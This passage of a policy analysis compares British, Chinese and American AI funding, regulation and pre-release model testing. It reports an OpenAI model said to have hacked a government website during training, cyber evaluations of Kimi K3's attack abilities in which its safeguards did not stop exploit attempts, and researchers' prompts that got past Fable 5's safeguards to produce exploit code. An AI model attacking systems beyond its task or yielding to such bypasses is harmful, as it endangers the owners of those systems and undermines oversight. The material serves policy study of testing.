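| Recipient | New money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | testing models, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
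| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI for cyber defence |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | investment in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million | products for health care, AI security and safe adoption |

The last figure seems to have risen by Budget day. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, lists £80 million for procurement and a total of £140 million for Sovereign AI. Professional Security also reports £140 million.

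AISI's extra £120 million equals nearly two years of its spending, which Reporter.gr puts at about £66 million a year. Reporter.gr also says that the government allocated the institute £240 million in 2025. The Treasury did not say how many years the new money has to cover or how many staff it would pay for. The institute may find it harder to recruit specialists than to get funding, because it competes with developers for them, and MPs have warned that its work depends on its access to talent.

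The Treasury announced £120 million each for the testing institute and the Sovereign AI programme. A government pursuing growth from AI can evidently increase spending on testing at the same time. British ministers present growth and testing as complementary. The Treasury argues that managing AI risks gives investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourages businesses to adopt the technology. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan similarly told a committee that people too often think of adoption and safety as a trade-off.

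But the growth policy may not be why the government pledged more money for testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with a series of security incidents. News emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. On 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Those events could have led even a government with no growth target to spend more on testing.

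Britain also loses relatively little by testing other countries' models. If AISI finds a problem and an American company delays a launch, no British developer misses a milestone. A government with a national champion near the frontier would have more to lose. techUK had asked for the extra AISI funding, and companies have reason to want it because the state pays for the tests and developers can still refuse them.

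These spending figures don't show how much testing developers do themselves. OpenAI or Anthropic could test more because AISI might expose a careless result, or test less and let AISI do some of the work. AISI's budget could be the same in either case. Researchers would need each developer's figures for testing days, staff and compute from before and after AISI gained or lost access. The weeks without access in September 2026 would be useful to study, although the models released then also differed from earlier ones.

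The Budget gave the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is separate from AISI, and nobody has suggested that the credits affect any evaluation. But the credits are worth more than the institute's new funding, and the government presents them as a vote of confidence in Britain.

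### The growth duty on regulators

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires many British regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they regulate. In particular, they must consider how acting only when necessary and in proportion to the problem helps growth. Ministers decide by order which regulators the duty covers, and they added Ofcom, the communications regulator, in 2024. The duty does not make growth a regulator's main aim or excuse companies from the law.

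At present, the duty has little effect on frontier models before release. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator lack the power to approve or refuse new AI products. Because none of them decides whether a frontier model may be released, the duty can't speed up that decision. AISI is not a regulator, so the duty does not apply to its tests.

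The duty to consider growth may matter more after release. If a chatbot breaks online safety rules, for example, Ofcom would have to consider growth as well as harm when choosing how to respond. The duty could also become important if Parliament created an AI regulator, and ministers would then have to decide whether to apply it to the new body. If they did, the regulator would face a version of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because a delayed launch is easier to see than an accident that a test prevented.

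### No frontier AI bill

An earlier plan would have given the testing institute's work a legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a government bill that would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and put the testing institute at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced the bill by autumn 2026.

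At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (quoted in Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

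Both parts of the argument are weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, says that Narayan overstated the law, because training on copyrighted work without a licence exposes a developer to civil claims but is unlikely to be a crime. The government is also trying to end the shortage of data centres through its Growth Zones. Neither point applies to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are mostly what AISI tests.

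Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator on 14 September. The committee objects in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law applies mainly when someone uses AI, which leaves responsibility with users more than designers. Regulators can't test systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. The committee wants stricter duties for riskier systems, without unjustified burdens on business.

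Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) say in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's analysis, that the proposed body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones. They doubt that one regulator could understand every industry that uses AI. This objection applies more to a single regulator for hospitals, banks and law firms than to one that checks a handful of frontier developers.

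The Commons committee that had questioned Narayan in July, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and given a wider remit, went further on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to access models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of any power to halt a release. The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI that could pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This separation would let AISI supply technical evidence while another body enforced the rules. It might also make developers more cautious about volunteering information to AISI if they expected the regulator to use it against them.

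The committee's case rests partly on growth. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that businesses and the public won't adopt technology they don't trust. Britain could also sell its testing expertise abroad. If the committee is right, a testing law would help Britain meet an adoption target, though it might still slow the arrival of new models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the delays there must have had other causes.

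On 19 October the government proposed a narrower change, an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Smith argues that ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, because a developer might count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much smaller power to gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

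Miller's reading fits the other evidence better. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen, and says detailed rules will follow. A month after the government tabled the amendment, the Commons committee still listed access to models among the missing powers. The detailed rules could be broader, but the amendment does not yet create a general duty to test frontier models before release.

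At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Developers can decline the offer.

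## China's adoption targets and local officials

China requires some AI tests by law, whereas British ministers can only invite frontier developers to accept them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, also set a national target for how widely people use AI. The target is part of its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

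### What the 70 per cent counts

In its plan, the State Council (2025, CSET translation) wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Chinese text (国务院, 2025) refers to applications "such as" these, so the list is open-ended. Smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables.

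The plan doesn't specify what the 70 per cent is a percentage of, and readers have interpreted it differently. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes it as the adoption of AI applications in the six priority areas. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes it to mean more than 70 per cent of people in China. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it.

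If officials count people, anyone who buys a phone with a built-in assistant might qualify, and ordinary phone sales would account for much of the progress towards the target. If they count companies, a factory that uses one agent to sort invoices might count as much as one that runs its production line with AI. Under any of these definitions, China could reach 70 per cent with models that already exist, whereas South Korea couldn't meet its rank target that way.

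The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) repeats the AI Plus policy and aims to raise the core digital industries from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. According to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race*, it also promises AI adoption across the full supply chain and an AI security system. State television's summary, 央视网's *【新思想引领新征程】推进数字中国建设 打造高质量发展新引擎*, adds coordinated construction of computing facilities, models and datasets. But the plan's 20 main indicators do not include an AI adoption rate, so the 70 and 90 per cent adoption goals get their force mainly from the State Council's document and the local plans that copy it.

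### From Beijing to Chongqing

The State Council addressed AI Plus to every province and ministry and told them to adapt it to local conditions. Chongqing, a province-level municipality of about 32 million people in the south-west, responded by bringing the deadline forward. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's December action plan, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption in 2026 and more than 80 per cent in 2027.

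The city then published a longer plan in July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). It has 13 indicators, including these:

| Indicator | 2025 | Goal for 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of new devices, agents and similar applications | no figure | 90% | expected |
| Available AI computing capacity, in PFLOPS | 30,000 | 150,000 | expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | expected |
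| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | expected |
| Leading AI scientists and engineers | 15 | 50 | expected |
| Size of core AI industries | no figure | 250 billion yuan | expected |
| Illegal information in training data | no figure | at most 5% | binding |
| Acceptable model output | no figure | at least 90% | binding |

(One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second.)

Chongqing was due to pass 70 per cent adoption within five months, but its government published no starting figure. It promises to build a monitoring system for AI indicators in line with national arrangements. Officials may therefore define adoption after they have promised the result, which would make the target easy to meet and nearly useless as a measure of what changed.

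The action plan assigns each task to named departments, under a coordinating group led by the executive vice mayor. Manufacturing, for example, belongs mainly to the economy and information commission, which issued its own targets 17 days later. 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”实施方案* (2025) calls for 90 per cent of the city's larger industrial companies to use digital design tools by 2027, and for 40 "future factories". For factories, the policy is mostly a request to buy and use software. The corresponding national plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

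Chongqing also uses performance reviews to encourage state-owned companies to spend on AI. When it assesses a company's profit, it adds back any AI spending the company recorded as research. A company that would have earned 100 million yuan but spends 10 million on AI research reports a profit of 90 million, and the city assesses it as if it had earned 100 million. The spending therefore doesn't hurt managers in the review, whether or not the AI works.

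It is less clear what officials stand to gain or lose. Neither Chongqing document ties promotion to the adoption rate, although the city published the action plan in abridged form and the longer plan promises a better evaluation system. Chinese officials have had career incentives tied to numerical targets in other fields, including workplace deaths, so a similar link is plausible here. But the evidence from Chongqing shows only assigned tasks, deadlines and progress reviews.

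### Vouchers, funds and the computing network

Chongqing also lowers the price of AI for companies by giving them compute vouchers, which help them rent processing time to train or run models and to label or analyse data. The municipal government wants more money for the vouchers, plans to apply for national ones, and is considering a version that pays for tokens, the small units of text that companies often use to price access to a model. A token voucher would reward use directly, because a company could spend it on somebody else's finished model without training anything.

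The city encourages large investors to set up AI funds that back small companies early. It also wants lenders to offer "compute loans" and accept algorithms, intellectual property and rights to use data as collateral. At the national level, the State Council asks for more public funding, government procurement and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait a long time for a return. None of these texts makes a voucher, loan or investment depend on a safety test, though Chongqing plans to offer compliance testing to one-person companies.

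The compute increasingly comes from a national network. For several years, China has been building data centres in its western regions, where land and power are cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Chongqing is one of the network's hubs, and its companies are also building capacity in Hami, in Xinjiang, under a separate scheme. The 150,000 PFLOPS in Chongqing's plan is capacity the city can dispatch, which may include chips in Xinjiang. If Xinjiang counts the same chips towards its own target, adding the two totals will count them twice.

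### Many robot clusters and few frontier developers

Local governments tend to choose the same industries. Chongqing's plan names 14 districts and development zones that should build clusters in embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls), 12 for intelligent cars and eight for low-altitude aircraft such as drones. Other provinces want the same products. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, reports that Zhejiang wants its larger AI device companies to earn over 500 billion yuan by 2027, while Shandong wants about 400 billion yuan from AI devices in 2026. Some of this overlap is healthy competition, but Chongqing's 14 embodied AI clusters will probably include several that exist only because the plan called for them.

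Computing capacity can be duplicated in the same way, and splitting it among many centres slows frontier training. Chongqing's figure is 30,000 PFLOPS. Working as one machine at the 40 per cent efficiency used earlier for South Korea, that capacity would need about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act. If the same chips were divided equally among 30 separate centres, each centre would need nearly eight years. The city's plan mentions energy upgrades for "old, small and scattered" data centres, so at least some of its capacity is scattered. The dispatch platform can send many small jobs to such centres, but it can't easily combine the centres into one large training cluster.

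Even Chongqing's 2030 goal of 150,000 PFLOPS is modest by frontier standards. If the city is counting 16-bit operations, that is roughly the output of 150,000 H100 chips, less than a tenth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025. Chongqing plans to share it among hundreds of companies.

Frontier training in China is concentrated largely because chips are scarce, and AI Plus has little to do with it. The country has a much smaller share of the world's compute than the United States, which favours the few companies that can assemble a large cluster and pay for the electricity. Moonshot AI, a private company in Beijing, trained Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The adoption targets may bring such companies customers, but unlike South Korea's contest, they don't require the state to pick a winner.

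AI specialists may be harder to spread across regions than chips. Chongqing aims to increase its number of leading AI specialists from 15 to 50 and offers promising young researchers long-term support. The State Council encourages companies to retain staff with shares and stock options, which favours private developers whose shares might become very valuable. A district government with a new robot cluster has little comparable to offer.

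The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. This advice may keep skills in the country and protect company secrets. It also makes it harder for the people who build Chinese frontier models to work with American safety researchers, who would need their cooperation to test any unreleased model.

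### What the state checks

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies register a chatbot before they launch it. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so they don't apply when a developer first finds out what a new model can do.

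The accompanying national standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When a company draws a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers.

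Chongqing's two binding indicators use the same 90 and 5 per cent limits. All the growth figures in its plan, including the adoption target, are expected rather than binding, so on paper the city's officials have more room to miss that target than the content standard. South Korea's contest appears to have had no comparable pass mark for safety.

But a good result on this kind of test is poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. A model could give acceptable answers to 950 of 1,000 questions on politics, discrimination and privacy, and still be able to break into a company's network. The test would not detect this, because nobody gives the model tools and several hours to try.

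Chongqing's plan comes closest to addressing loss-of-control risks in its measures for AI agents. The city wants to explore limits on what highly autonomous agents may do, test them in a "regulatory sandbox", and build a circuit breaker for emergencies. It also promises action against automated cyberattacks, but sets no numerical targets or deadlines for any of these measures. The plan supports AI for drug discovery and biomanufacturing but includes no test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

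AI Plus has similar gaps. It calls on officials to improve security assessment and registration, and lists risks including opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security, so an official told to strengthen it can comply by adding content filters, improving cyber defences or testing the model itself.

National guidance is broader. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons as well as loss of human control. But it is only guidance, and it sets no score that a model must reach before release. Chinese policymakers evidently know about these risks, but the firm pass marks they have set so far are for content.

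Chinese developers also publish fewer advance commitments. None of the 12 frontier safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. A company without a published framework may still run serious tests, but outsiders can't check its results against rules it set beforehand.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot warned users in Kimi K3's release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises customers to set explicit limits if an agent has to stay within certain boundaries. This is useful to careful customers, but it leaves whoever deploys the model responsible for containing it.

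### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, published a joint evaluation of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

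The first test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, passing milestones on the way. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running code of its own choice on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

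In the second test, evaluators gave each model initial access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

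Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in either test. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended network from end to end.

Several details make the capability scores less certain than they look:

- One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.
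- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the target.
- Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone.
- The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and don't show how well the American safeguards would have worked.

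The finding on safeguards matters more because Kimi K3's weights are now public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released them under a custom licence, so others can run the model on their own machines. If Moonshot later trains the model to refuse to help with attacks, people who downloaded the first version can keep using it. AISI planned to repeat its tests on the public weights. It had already tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

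None of this measures the effect of AI Plus. The evaluators tested one finished model. They had no Moonshot model from before August 2025 to compare it with, and no record of how many days or chips Moonshot spent on safety. Weak cyber safeguards could result from a hurried release, a lack of specialists, or a decision that customers want a coding model that rarely refuses. Moonshot might also have judged that refusals were pointless in a model whose users can retrain it. A national target could have contributed to any of these, but each could also have happened without one.

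### Speed and approval

The adoption targets arguably reward speed. Chongqing set itself an earlier deadline than the national one without saying how it would measure success, and its officials will want products on the market soon. AI Plus also directs officials to allow for trial and error in applications and to support open-source models, which spread quickly and cannot be recalled. Developers that expect provinces and state companies to choose suppliers over the next year or two have a reason to release early.

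Existing models can meet an adoption target, so the pressure may fall mostly on installers and the makers of agents. They might cut the safety work of checking that a system works reliably in a particular hospital or factory. Chongqing promises strict entry rules for high-risk uses, which could protect some of that work. It also promises a lighter approach to low-risk uses and an observation period before it regulates new technologies.

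The need for state approval, by contrast, gives companies a strong commercial reason to find bad answers before the regulator does. A company that fails the content assessment risks losing access to the Chinese public, a loss far greater than any compute voucher could offset. Approval is worth more in a larger market, so AI Plus could increase this kind of testing if it brings in customers.

The evidence for the second reading is better because it rests on a legal requirement with a pass mark, while the link between adoption targets and earlier releases is inferred from incentives. But both effects can occur in the same company. A company could do less cyber testing because it has to run the tests required for registration, which is a version of the multitask problem.

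Changing the standard would be a good way to test whether the need for approval or the pressure to release early matters more to developers. If regulators required companies to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a pass mark for the safeguards, developers that care mainly about approval should add those tests within a release or two. If they instead rushed models out before the rule took effect, that would suggest the pressure to release early is stronger than it now appears.

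## Private investment and federal backing in the United States

Companies pay for most of the computing power that American frontier developers use. The federal government helps with permits, land, electricity, export support, contracts and lighter rules, and its stated aim is to stay ahead of China. It has no equivalent of South Korea's contest or China's adoption target. Official policy rejects licensing for AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models, and the company had to take both offline worldwide.

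### Who pays

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. The total includes warehouses and offices as well as chips and data centres, so AI accounts for only part of it.

Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, is mainly a private project, although President Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025. The announced plan was to invest $500 billion over four years from private sources. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with state backing, so some of the initial money was public, but it came from a foreign state. Trump endorsed the project and promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. Abilene, Texas, which has the first site, agreed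 to waive most of the property tax. Tax breaks of this kind don't appear in any federal AI budget.

The federal government didn't buy the chips, so it can't withhold payment until a developer finishes its safety tests. It could attach conditions to permits and land, but these mostly go to data centre builders, which often aren't the companies that train the models.

### Federal programmes and public compute

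The main policy document is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". It lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies and has no budget of its own. Agencies are to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up environmental reviews, open federal land to data centres, and help companies export packages of American chips, models and software. The plan also includes, as part of winning the race, more government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

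The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, applies AI to science. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced over $320 million in funding for the work, as well as agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The mission has at least some connection to testing, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, signed an agreement in August 2026 to work with the department under the mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

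The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves people with no such laboratory. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. American researchers and teachers can apply for time on public supercomputers and for cloud credits that companies donate. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The four big technology companies plan to spend that much about every 31 hours in 2026. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the resource.

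Public machines are growing but remain much smaller than private ones. The Department of Energy has announced Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago that will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the chip speeds used earlier for South Korea, that is equivalent to roughly 225,000 H100s, or an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. Many research projects will share Solstice, so independent researchers who want to test models at a developer's scale would still have to ask the developer.

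### Pressure without a number

American officials have no growth target to miss, but the United States does aim to stay first, ahead of China. An official who proposes a new rule therefore has to explain why it won't help China catch up.

The clearest result has been the removal of rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before it was due to take effect. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a law firm briefing, says the Biden administration's rule would have restricted exports of advanced chips by country and of certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Some in the industry had predicted that the rule would damage American competitiveness. The new administration shared the rule's aim of keeping American AI technology from adversaries and promised a replacement.

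The length of a test has also been negotiable. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for government testing. A draft from May would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with outside partners, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed allows up to 30, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. This two-thirds cut, made before anyone had used the scheme, is unusually direct evidence of pressure to shorten testing. It doesn't show whether concern about China or the companies' own launch plans had more influence, and companies have reason to cite China when they want a shorter test.

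Race models suggest that a US lead over China would do little to make American developers more careful. In the Armstrong model, a long lead lets a developer be more careful, but OpenAI's closest rivals include Google and Anthropic, and a national lead over China doesn't give any of those three a lead over the others. A common rule for American developers could slow them all down without changing their order. A government that believes any delay helps China would find such a rule hard to accept, even if the US lead might allow it.

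### How the government tests models

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that helped to test Kimi K3, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Like Britain's AISI, it needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. Anthropic, for example, had worked with federal testers for nearly two years by June 2026.

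The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the price South Korea's science ministry pays, that would rent about 160 B200 chips for a year and leave nothing for staff. Serious tests of a frontier model therefore depend on compute from the company that made it.

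The centre also lacks a permanent director. Officials hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell without published reports.

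Some work has continued in public. In October the centre and Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. This is useful evidence about safeguards in general, but a company-run benchmark is different from a government report on a particular model before its release.

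Executive Order 14409 gives the leading role to other agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials were to take these steps within 60 days:

1. Several agencies develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
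3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that defenders of important systems get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can offer no time at all. The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the scheme. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so there could be more time for testing if the developer then waits before releasing it to the public.

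The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It did not publish the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

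### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the government placed export controls on both.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model. Anthropic turns both off for everyone. |
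| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions. |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdraws the controls. |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again. |

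The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for Americans as well.

Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that it gave no basis for the restrictions (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard). Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it.

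The evidence seems to have come from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration.

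If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product restored. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's account of the government's findings.

Lutnick's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier specifies that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but that wording doesn't cancel powers from other laws. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

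Export control specialists told Reuters that the power might not extend to this case. Customers use a model like Fable 5 remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also questions whether the government can decide who uses an AI system. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the settlement did not resolve the question.

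A year earlier, the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some closed models under published terms. By later writing to a single company instead, the Commerce Department kept the ability to restrict a model but gave developers no way to know in advance what would trigger a restriction. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown expects this approach to create uncertainty for cloud companies as well as developers.

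Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that federal testers, Britain's AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Two thousand hours is about a year's work for one person, so the effort was substantial, though small for a company of Anthropic's size. In the month before launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

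That history makes it hard to say what developers learned from the directive. A company that could lose its newest product over a bypass has a strong reason to look for bypasses first. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts customers' harmless coding work more often. But Anthropic had invited the government to test the model and still had to withdraw it after three days. Developers could conclude that a good relationship with officials protects them better than a good test result. They could also become less willing to let outsiders test their models, since a finding by another company's researchers led to the shutdown.

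Anthropic wants to replace case-by-case decisions with a shared scale for judging bypasses. The scale would rate each bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Publishing the scale would keep the incentive to find serious bypasses and make a shutdown over minor ones less likely. But developers are drafting it, and they benefit if most findings count as minor.

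DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing them. Anthropic said it would give federal testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

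In this case, Anthropic promised more resources for testing after a government acted. It has not said how many chips or people this involves, and some of the commitments restate work it was already doing. The promise also came in response to a security order, so it is weak evidence of how a growth policy would affect testing.

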